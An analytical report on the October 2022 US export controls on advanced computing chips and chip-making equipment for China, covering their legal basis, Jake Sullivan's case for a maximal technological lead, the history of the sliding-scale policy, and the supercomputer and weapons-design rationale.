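# The Military-Modernization Case for the October 2022 US Chip and Chip-Equipment Controls

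## What the October 2022 rule did and how it had to be justified

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released a rule that cut China off from the most powerful computing chips and from the equipment needed to make them. These chips do the calculations in supercomputers and in the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

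In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave four reasons for acting. It said China was rapidly developing faster supercomputers, using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, using AI to track its own citizens, and modernizing its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with computing that made military decisions faster and autonomous systems more accurate. Military modernization is the broadest of the four, because BIS's opening paragraphs counted weapons of mass destruction as part of it and treated only human rights abuses as separate.

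Even if all of this is true of China, readers can still ask whether each fact justifies the control that BIS attached to it, and whether these were the officials' actual reasons. Answering either question requires some knowledge of how American export controls work, because the law limits which reasons officials can usefully give.

### How a US export control works

According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021), the State Department licenses US exports of munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Advanced chips are dual-use because the same processor can model the weather or a missile in flight.

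Most dual-use controls start from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and one or more reasons for control. An exporter checks those reasons against the destination to find out whether a sale needs a licence. In October 2022 BIS created the number 3A090 for advanced computing chips and required a licence to send them to China. How far a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on the policy under which officials review applications. Under case-by-case review they weigh the customer and the level of the technology, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

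Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote. To add one, it needs "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the organisation has acted, or may well act, against US security or foreign policy. BIS can also restrict exports for a particular use, so that an exporter who knows an item is intended for that use must apply for a licence. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability (the law firm Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology*, 2022), so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking the customer.

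Factories outside the United States make the most advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made goods under US control if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the rule to named organisations on the Entity List, to reach foreign suppliers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

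A recent case shows how far it reaches. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Bosch had produced the goods outside the United States and shipped them from outside it. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, describes the reach as close to total for high-end chips, because every one of them relies on some American technology.

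### From the August letters to the October rule

BIS began by imposing licence requirements on two companies. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the largest producer of graphics processors, that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) received a similar notice. BIS used "is informed" letters, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company without first writing a general rule. It rarely uses such letters, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022).

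Nvidia disclosed the restriction on 31 August, and McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, wrote that up to $400 million in sales was at risk. TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China* quotes the government's reason from the company's filing: the chips might be diverted to a "military end use" or a military user.

On 16 September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project. He argued that the United States should drop its "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead and keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The international-law account describes the speech as a signal of the coming rule and its rationale. That reading is fair with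 hindsight, but Sullivan announced no rule, and he referred to "competitors" without naming China in the sentences that set out the new approach.

BIS released the rule three weeks later, on 7 October, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 13 October. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The restrictions on chip-making equipment took effect on 7 October, those on the work of US persons on 12 October, and those on chips, supercomputers and the listed Chinese organisations on 21 October. BIS accepted comments until 12 December. On 7 October it also released a separate rule on companies whose bona fides it could not verify, which can easily be confused with the chip controls in news coverage.

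### What the rule contained

*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release of 7 October, divides the rule into nine parts, which amount to six controls. BIS estimated how many extra licence applications it would receive for most of these controls.

| Control | What now needed a licence | In force (2022) | Extra applications expected per year |
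|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, bound for China | 21 October | 1,600 |
| Supercomputers | Chips, computers and other specified items for a supercomputer in China | 21 October | 5 |
| 28 Chinese organisations | A wider range of foreign-made goods, on top of existing limits | 21 October | No separate figure |
| Chip-making equipment | Certain advanced machines bound for China | 7 October | 50 |
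| Chip factories and toolmakers | Items for Chinese plants making advanced chips, or for making chip tools in China | 7 October | 25 |
| US persons | Help by Americans with making advanced chips in China | 12 October | 5 |

The chip and supercomputer controls overlap on purpose. BIS defined a supercomputer by its total computing power within a given volume, so a buyer could not avoid the controls by assembling one from many weaker parts. Both controls came with new foreign direct product rules and a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers.

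The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already put all 28 organisations on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, chip designers such as Phytium, and surveillance companies such as Dahua. Sending them anything under US jurisdiction already required a licence. The October 2022 rule extended that jurisdiction by applying a foreign direct product rule to them, much as BIS had done with Huawei. BIS explained that companies outside the United States make many supercomputer parts using American technology, and that ordinary controls would miss those parts. In September 2025 BIS added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics to the same category, citing the company's part in producing high-performance computing chips.

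The control on US persons is the least familiar of the six. It covers what Americans do as well as what they ship. An American engineer who services a machine in a Chinese factory making advanced chips needs a licence even if the machine is wholly foreign and outside US export rules. BIS's application figures are estimates of paperwork and a poor guide to effect. It expected five applications a year under this control, yet by January 2023, according to the international-law account, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

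BIS also treated factories differently depending on who owned them. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by companies from the United States or close allies got case-by-case review. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix soon received one-year licences for their operations in China. A temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, let foreign companies continue assembling and testing advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere. These exceptions suggest that the rule was aimed at what Chinese organisations could make and use, rather than at all advanced production in China.

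Together, the six controls changed what the government had to argue. The first Trump administration had worked mostly by naming firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Officials need only facts about a firm to name it, but to stop advanced chips going to any Chinese buyer, they need a claim about China as a whole that covers hospitals and games companies as well as weapons laboratories. BIS based this claim on military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its defence sector and civilian research and industry. If civilian buyers pass what they have to the armed forces, or if outsiders can't tell which ones do, a country-wide control is fairly easy to justify. Much of the military case therefore depends on how completely the policy works in practice, but the preamble contains much more about Beijing's intentions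 than about the policy's results.

### Why the law calls for national security and foreign policy

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supplied the legal basis for the rule and set out the purposes that controls may serve. Under the U.S. Code, the government may restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country to the detriment of American security, or restrict them where necessary to further US foreign policy significantly. The more detailed purposes include preventing weapons proliferation, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights. They also include maintaining technological leadership, but Congress tied this to keeping American firms competitive abroad and told officials to avoid controls that would harm that leadership. An agency that wants to restrict chips therefore has a strong reason to describe the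 danger in terms of security and foreign policy. BIS also had to choose a "reason for control" for the new list entries, and it chose regional stability, a foreign-policy category. The usual test is whether an export could help "alter or destabilize a region's military balance", according to the online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Regional stability*. The Department of Commerce's *Regional Stability* (2005) described the category as traditionally covering goods designed for military purposes and dual-use goods for manufacturing military equipment. Data-centre processors do not fit that description well, and BIS gave them their own licensing policy, which refers to security, foreign policy and human rights.

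The statute bears even more directly on the control over US persons. Congress authorised the government to regulate what Americans do, as distinct from what they export, only in relation to a short list of matters that includes nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and, in October 2022, foreign military intelligence services. Making memory chips is not on the list, so BIS had to connect it to a matter that was. It argued that advanced chips supply the computing needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that military-civil fusion prevents an engineer from knowing which chips will be used for those purposes. The wording of the statute therefore partly explains why a passage about servicing factory equipment mentions nuclear weapons. The concern may still have been sincere, but how prominently the text features nuclear weapons is an unreliable measure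 of how much they mattered to officials.

BIS needed a lawful reason for the controls but did not have to prove it in public. The U.S. Code exempts these controls from the usual requirement of advance notice and comment, and from the usual route to judicial review. The 2018 act has a slower procedure for emerging technologies that includes a comment period, but BIS declined to use it for the equipment controls, citing urgency. The preamble cites some evidence, chiefly earlier Entity List findings and a passage on China's growing nuclear arsenal from the intelligence agencies' April 2021 threat assessment. Outsiders had no formal chance to challenge this evidence before the controls took effect.

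### What officials said, what they built and what they expected

Arguments about the rule often confuse its stated rationale, its design and the motives behind it, which require different evidence. The preamble, the press release and the speeches establish the reasons officials gave in public. The performance limits, the choice of machines and the exceptions are evidence of what the controls were built to do. Showing what officials privately expected or wanted requires testimony, internal documents or conduct that would be hard to explain otherwise.

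The August letters show how the three can differ. The government told Nvidia that its reason was military use. In its October press release, BIS described the same letters as covering chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications", which concerns what the chips are good for. The two descriptions are compatible, since armed forces use AI, but neither reveals how capable the officials thought AI would become.

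That last point matters because some readers suspect that the controls were really about transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI would have an effect on the economy, science or military power comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AGI would be able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A system that could do only scientific research might be transformative without being AGI, while an AGI that cost too much to run might change little. The AI in the preamble is more modest than either, and someone who thought AGI unrealistic could still agree with everything BIS wrote about it. BIS described software for radar, jamming, signals intelligence, logistics and surveillance, and noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

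The rule does not mention AGI, but BIS had no legal use for the term. The statute would have led it to write about weapons, armed forces and human rights whether its officials were thinking of better radar or of machines that outthink people. The text is therefore little evidence of what they had in mind. The omission does not show that nobody in government expected AGI, or that the rule had a hidden agenda.

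In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) told an audience at the National War College that since taking office in 2021 he had had to grapple with what made AI "so potentially transformative". This is some evidence of early interest at a senior level, but he was speaking two years after the rule. His comparisons also included the internet and space flight as well as electrification, so by "transformative" he may have meant something looser than an industrial revolution.

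## Sullivan's argument for as large a lead as possible

In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan addressed how far behind the United States wanted China to stay. BIS did not explain this in the preamble to the October 2022 rule.

Sullivan spent most of the speech on research spending, skilled immigration and alliances. He gave export controls five short paragraphs and never set out the case for them as a formal argument. The White House text does contain the parts of one, though, and they fit together roughly as follows:

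1. A few technologies will matter far more than the rest "over the coming decade". Sullivan imagined 80 percent of American success turning on 20 percent of the technologies.
2. Computing is one of three such families, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. It includes microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI, and it drives scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization.
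3. Within computing, advanced logic chips (which process data) and advanced memory chips (which store it) are foundational.
4. The United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but the strategic environment has changed.
5. The United States must therefore keep as large a lead as possible in these chips.

Military modernization is only one of three things that Sullivan said computing drives, and he described America's technological edge as a domestic issue as well as a security one. So someone who cared only about economic growth could accept most of his argument.

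Sullivan said little about how the strategic environment had changed. He came closest near the end, when he mentioned a competitor determined to overtake the United States and ready to spend almost without limit. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, provides some of the background. In August 2022 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official said the exercises did not cause the controls but "clarified" the need to act quickly. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100. This background helps explain why the administration acted in the autumn of 2022, but not why a lead of two generations had become too small.

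### The sliding scale

For decades, American officials had wanted only a limited technological lead over their rivals. The historians Krige and Daniels (2023) write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* that by the 1970s the main goal of the control system was to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily significant technology. A sliding scale serves that goal by raising the export limit as the best products improve, so that older products become exportable while the lead stays the same.

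In the 1990s, for example, regulators measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to send computers above a certain speed to China, which was in the same category as Russia, India and several other countries. Washington kept raising that threshold.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
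|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling roughly every 16 months. A Pentium III, the processor in many home computers of the time, reached at most about 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The January 2001 limit was about 32 times that.

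The Clinton administration explained its reasoning in the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999). Manufacturers were about to sell tens of thousands of machines above the old limit, and the government did not think it could control machines so common. It promised to review the limits every six months. It also reported that the national security agencies could find "no definitive line" between computing power that was useful to armed forces and computing power that wasn't. The limit was therefore based on what was on the market, not on an estimate of how much computing a Chinese weapons designer needed.

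Officials did not always check what was on the market, either. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (August 2002) that the government had raised the computer limit seven times since 1993, by a factor of nearly a thousand. The government justified the last increase by forecasting that ten companies would soon be selling machines of that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was selling them. The forecast had come from the industry, whose representatives had also told defence officials that China was the long-term market that mattered.

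The government followed a similar unwritten practice for chip-making equipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an April report on semiconductors with the same main title, describes an effort to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. A generation means one step down in the size of a chip's smallest features. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that this was their policy. GAO replied that the under secretary in charge of export controls had described the practice in 2001 and confirmed it in 2002.

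The practice failed by its own standard. In 1986 Chinese factories were seven to ten years behind American ones. By 2002 GAO put the gap at two years or less, and China's best plants were within a generation of the leading edge. This supports Sullivan's argument, because a policy that aims for a modest lead and misses can leave no lead at all. But GAO traced the improvement to European, Japanese and American chipmakers that had built plants in China. It also found that no other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country forum on dual-use exports, considered China's purchases of chip-making equipment a cause for concern. If Washington had aimed for a five-generation lead in 1995, the same foreign suppliers would still have been selling equipment to China.

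In March 2021 a two-generation lead still had influential supporters. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to study what AI meant for security, proposed in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that the United States aim to stay two generations ahead of China in cutting-edge microelectronics. According to a Reuters report published in The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted to formalise a "longstanding regulatory practice". It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively refuse licences for the machines that print the finest circuits. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could damage the American industry enough to leave the country worse off.

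The commission's proposed controls would eventually have gone further than its goal of a two-generation lead. It proposed to deny China machines capable of making chips at 16 nanometres and below. If that threshold stayed fixed, China would be more than two generations behind once the leading edge had advanced far enough. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, later joined the Biden administration, as did several think-tank analysts who had argued for similar controls.

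### Why a fixed limit widens the gap

Suppose the performance of the world's best chip doubles every two years, and call each doubling a generation. One rule permanently caps the performance of chips China may buy at 100 units. Another lets China buy chips that are two generations old.

| Year | Best chip | Fixed limit | Lead under fixed limit | Sliding limit | Lead under sliding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
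| 0 | 100 | 100 | none | 25 | 4 times |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 2 times | 50 | 4 times |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 4 times | 100 | 4 times |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 8 times | 200 | 4 times |
| 8 | 1,600 | 100 | 16 times | 400 | 4 times |

Under the fixed limit, the lead grows by about 41 percent a year even though nobody tightens the limit, while under the sliding limit the lead stays at four times. The fixed limit is more generous than the sliding one until year 4, so a government can drop the sliding scale without announcing a harsh limit at the start, just by no longer raising the limit.

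The table shows what China is allowed to buy, which can differ from what it has. If Chinese factories can make a 200-unit chip, a ban on buying anything above 100 achieves very little, which is one reason BIS also controlled chipmaking equipment. Buyers can also link many weaker chips together or smuggle in banned ones.

BIS not only kept the limit in place but tightened it. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule by designing modified chips, the A800 and H800, that China could legally buy, and a year later BIS banned those too. In August 2025, The Wire China reports, the second Trump administration reversed a ban on selling China Nvidia's H20 chip and a comparable AMD chip, in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the debate over the H20 and the more powerful H200 as moving back towards a sliding scale, the policy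 Sullivan declared out of date in 2022, this time with limits based on performance.

### The lesson from Russia

Sullivan also drew on the sanctions against Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut it off from a wide range of technology. By September, Sullivan said, Russia was using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could over time "degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities.

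Sullivan was describing a control that weakens the forces an adversary already has, as well as keeping it from getting capabilities it lacks. An army at war loses missiles and vehicles every day, and if it can't buy chips for the replacements, it has to build fewer or worse ones.

China was not at war in 2022, so its forces were not losing equipment that needed replacing. Controls could still weaken them, but slowly, as computers aged and factory machines went without parts and servicing. The dishwasher example also fits the broad controls on Russia much better than a control on the most advanced chips. If a weapon can run on a chip from a kitchen appliance, then cheap, old chips are militarily useful, and the October 2022 rule left China free to buy those. The evidence was less than seven months old at the time, and Russia has since continued to obtain Western chips through intermediaries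 in other countries.

William Reinsch, a senior Commerce official in the Clinton years, raised a different doubt within days of the speech. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* (2022), he took Sullivan to be using Russia as a template. He pointed out that allies had rallied against Russia in a crisis, but he wasn't sure they would join a long contest with China. He was partly right, since the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow the United States in January 2023 but never went as far as Washington wanted.

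The idea also probably didn't come from the Russia sanctions. According to The Wire China, Biden's staff had been working on the China controls since the transition, and the president had approved them by early 2022. Two people told the magazine that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the government wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. On that account, the China plan shaped the Russia sanctions. The sanctions' apparent success may have made officials more confident, but they had chosen their course on China before they could see any results in Russia.

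### From "foundational" to "as large as possible"

The speech is weakest where Sullivan argues from the importance of chips to the need for as large a lead as possible. Calling chips foundational means that many other things depend on them, and the Congressional Research Service likewise describes them as "essential building blocks of other technologies", including AI. That is a good reason not to fall behind, but it doesn't show that a lead of four generations is better than a lead of two by enough to justify the drawbacks. Sullivan also needed the premise that each addition to the lead gains more security than it loses, which he didn't state.

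The security agencies' 1999 finding that no clear line separates militarily useful computing from the rest can be used to argue for either lower or higher limits. Sullivan could have argued that, if the agencies were right, no limit is safe and the lowest available one is the most cautious choice. But the Clinton administration had used the same finding to help justify raising the limits. What changed between 1999 and 2022 was how much officials feared China, which the finding does not address.

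A better reason is how quickly China caught up. It closed most of a seven-to-ten-year gap in about 15 years, so a lead of three or four years leaves little time to react if something goes wrong. But this supports a larger lead, not necessarily the largest possible one. A lead might also reinforce itself if better chips produced better AI, which then sped up research on everything else. That would be an argument for maximising the lead, but Sullivan made no claim in the speech about how powerful AI would become.

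Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council official whom several former colleagues describe as a key architect of the controls, gave an interview two weeks later, published in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said the administration looked for technologies that competitors would struggle to reproduce and that firms in other countries could not supply instead. His main example was chip-making equipment. He also said the United States needed "to try to extend absolute advantage" because the strategic environment was different. His criteria are sensible for deciding where a control will work, but they don't help anyone decide when a lead is big enough.

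By 2024 the administration had turned these criteria into a test. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions that officials asked themselves about a control:

- Which technologies are, or will become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hard to close, and where is it behind?
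- Could competitors quickly find substitutes?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build and keep together?

None of the four asks what a control costs American firms, or what size of lead would be enough.

Reinsch's main complaint about the September 2022 speech was the cost of strict controls. American chip companies fund research partly from export revenue, so a control that reduces their sales could slow the innovation it is supposed to protect. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) makes the same point about market leaders, which can reinvest more in each new generation. Sullivan gave the foundational role of a technology as a reason for strict controls, but more foundational technologies also have more civilian customers, so restricting them costs companies more in lost sales.

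So far the controls have cost Nvidia, the most prominent company affected, less than this argument would suggest. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, though China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because demand elsewhere grew faster. These figures don't show how much more Nvidia would have sold without the controls, or what Chinese rivals gained from its absence, but they don't suggest that it had to cut back its research.

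Taken literally, keeping "as large a lead as possible" would have required banning the sale to China of every chip and every machine that could make one, which the administration did not do. If Sullivan meant as large a lead as possible at a reasonable cost and with the cooperation of allies, his statement is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much cost is reasonable, which is what the dispute is about.

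### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan offered a limiting principle in a speech at Georgetown University on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rule. He called the controls "carefully tailored" and based on "straightforward national security concerns". He said the administration was putting into practice an idea that think tanks had discussed for years, "small yard, high fence", which means strictly protecting a small number of technologies. The yard would contain the chokepoints for foundational technologies, the points in a supply chain where a few American or allied firms control something everyone needs.

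In September, Reinsch had used almost the same image, higher fences around fewer items, to describe the policy he thought Sullivan was abandoning. Both men could use it because the October 2022 rule was narrow in the products it covered but broad in the industries it affected. It did not restrict the standard processors in personal computers and servers, Bernstein analysts noted, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. But whole industries were coming to rely on the products it did cover, from car makers working on self-driving to aerospace firms.

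The yard has also grown. After revising the controls in October 2023, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, and in January 2025 it issued a framework for AI chip sales worldwide. Sullivan had said in October 2024 that the yard was small and that he did not want to expand it "needlessly". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War, concludes that even a small yard tends to grow, making enforcement harder and tempting allies to defect. By December 2025 ITIF was calling for the "small yard, high fence" strategy to be revived, which suggests that it no longer thought the existing controls followed that strategy.

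CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes part of this growth to BIS's static technical criteria, which let companies design products that fell just under the limits. BIS then had to revise the criteria. The goal of the largest possible lead also contributed, because it gives officials a reason to close every gap that turns up, whereas officials who wanted a two-generation lead could stop once they had it.

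### The containment objection

Beijing disputed both that the controls were narrow and that they were about security. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them unfair and said they would harm global supply chains and the world's economic recovery. The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper, described a "savage attack on free trade". Gu Wenjun, who heads the Chinese chip research firm ICwise, wrote that the United States was determined "to use chips as a tool to contain China". Some American observers held similar views. Dylan Patel of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told Bloomberg that the two countries were now in an "economic war", as TechCentral reported.

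Krige and Daniels offer a more careful version of the criticism. They argue that the controls deliberately blur the line between military confrontation and economic competition, and that the United States has done this since the 1980s, when the rise of Japan's chip industry persuaded US officials that military strength depended on commercial strength. They add that China's military-civil fusion mirrors what the United States had been doing.

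What the president reportedly told his staff gives the objection some support. According to The Wire China, Biden wanted the chip controls narrow and urged officials to "use a scalpel", but four people remembered him saying "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China more broadly. These are recollections from anonymous sources, but it is hard to believe that officials who heard both instructions kept them entirely separate.

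"Containment" is an accurate description of the rule if the target was China's advanced chip industry. The rule was poorly suited to containing China's economy as a whole, because BIS spared ordinary processors and older chips and treated foreign-owned plants in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. People close to the policy had publicly described holding back the chip industry as an aim. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended in 2021 that export controls "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" with defence applications, as well as stop particular transfers. For the commission, slowing the industry was a means to a military end. A Chinese engineer who loses a supplier has little reason to care whether slowing the industry was the means or the end, and Sullivan made that distinction harder to see by setting a goal with no stopping point.

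On 12 December 2022 China requested formal consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a dispute there. WTO rules generally forbid governments to restrict exports and require them to treat their trading partners alike, and a licence requirement aimed at China is hard to reconcile with either rule. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

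The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them. Article XXI of the treaty makes an exception for actions a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and Washington has long held that each government decides for itself when the exception applies. Three days before China's request, a WTO panel had rejected that view in a case about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. One part of the exception covers trade in goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". If a panel judged the chip controls, the United States would therefore have good reason to argue that China's armed forces benefit from chips sold to civilians.

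China would have struggled to enforce a WTO ruling in its favor. The organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

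## Supercomputers and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons

Part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) case depended on particular weapons, unlike Sullivan's case for a large lead. In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", giving nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles as examples.

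The weapons-design argument justifies the controls only if American technology ends up in Chinese supercomputers, weapons designers use those supercomputers, and the extra computing gives them better weapons. BIS offered good evidence that American technology reached the machines and some evidence that weapons designers used them. It offered almost no evidence that the weapons improved, and it claimed only that the calculations did.

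### What the simulations compute

A simulation of this kind divides an object and its surroundings into a grid of small cells. For each cell, the computer stores quantities such as pressure, density and temperature. It calculates how they will change over a tiny interval, then repeats the calculation many thousands of times.

Smaller cells make a simulation more accurate but require far more computation. Halving the width of every cell in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time step usually has to halve too, so the computation grows 16-fold. A computer 10,000 times faster therefore allows cells only a tenth as wide. Designers can also use the extra power to include more of the physics, or to run one design hundreds of times with slightly different inputs.

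Nuclear explosions are especially hard to simulate because several processes interact within millionths of a second. Conventional explosives compress metal, neutrons multiply inside it and radiation carries energy outward. Scientists can't calculate all of this from basic physics alone, so they adjust their programs until the results match measurements from real explosions.

China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. A laboratory that can't set off a warhead can instead use old test data, small experiments and computer simulation to learn whether an old warhead still works, or whether a replacement part will spoil it. In one type of experiment, inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers produce fusion reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel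 told the Wall Street Journal that the United States and other countries use the results to refine the programs they use to maintain their stockpiles (Lin and Strumpf 2023, *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*).

The end of nuclear testing makes simulations more valuable but also harder to check. Because the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China only 45, Chinese scientists need simulations more than their American counterparts do, but have less test data to check them against.

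Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and some can manoeuvre in flight. Air behaves in such complex ways at those speeds that modelling it requires specialised software, according to Asia Times. Designers want to know how hot the missile's surface will get, how much drag it will face and whether it will bend or shake apart. An American researcher told The Washington Post for an October 2022 investigation that he would first simulate such a missile's flight on a computer, and test it in a wind tunnel only once the simulated missile could complete its mission.

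Nuclear-weapons designers may have no way to study a complete explosion except simulation. China can flight-test hypersonic missiles, which no treaty prohibits, and in 2021 it sent a hypersonic vehicle around the Earth. For missile designers, simulation saves time and expensive test flights. The rule's preamble does not distinguish between these two uses of simulation.

### What BIS already had on file

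BIS relied mainly on findings it had made when it put Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List in 2015, 2019 and 2021.

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, to the Entity List. According to its notice (BIS 2015), the university had used American processors and circuit boards to produce the supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. Each had ranked as the world's fastest computer, and TianHe-2 contained about 80,000 Intel chips.

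BIS said only that it believed the supercomputers played a part in "nuclear explosive activities", a legal category that covers research and maintenance as well as design, and it named no weapon or project. Lin and Strumpf found a partial connection to weapons work in a 2017 paper from a Beijing institute affiliated with China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory. The paper described the importance of Intel chips to TianHe-2 and to the analysis of nuclear reactors. The Federation of American Scientists says the institute does calculations for warhead design, but reactor analysis also has civilian uses.

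The June 2019 listings concerned exascale computing, the use of machines that can do a billion billion calculations per second. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), identified NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of China's effort. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. A research institute of the PLA's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute, whose mission was to support military modernization. BIS also reported that NUDT had kept buying American goods after 2015 under another name, using four addresses not on the list.

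These facts are specific, and outsiders could check some of them. They show that China's leading supercomputer builders worked for the armed forces, but not what calculations the armed forces ran. The purchases under another name also show how easily a determined buyer could evade a list of names.

In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations: four national supercomputing centres, two chip organisations connected with the Sunway line of supercomputers, and the chip designer Phytium. It said they supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, without specifying which of the seven did what. In the October 2022 rule BIS said that "the types of computing facilities" at these organisations were used to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. Because that statement describes what such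 computers can do, it doesn't establish whether these organisations' own computers had been used for that work.

A day before Phytium's listing, The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a supercomputer at a secretive military facility in southwest China that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Former US officials and Western analysts told the newspaper that the supercomputer ran on Phytium chips. Phytium had designed the chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan had made them with American machinery. Taiwan News reported that the manufacturer, TSMC, disputed the story and said it knew of none of its products being bound for military use.

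Between 2015 and 2021, the American contribution to Chinese supercomputing shifted from chips to the tools for designing and making them. TianHe-2 used Intel processors. Phytium's chips were Chinese designs that relied on American tools, so a control on American chips alone would not have covered them.

### How the rule tightened the existing limits

Sixteen of the 28 organisations in the October 2022 rule came from these three rounds of listings. Most of the other 12 are surveillance companies and universities.

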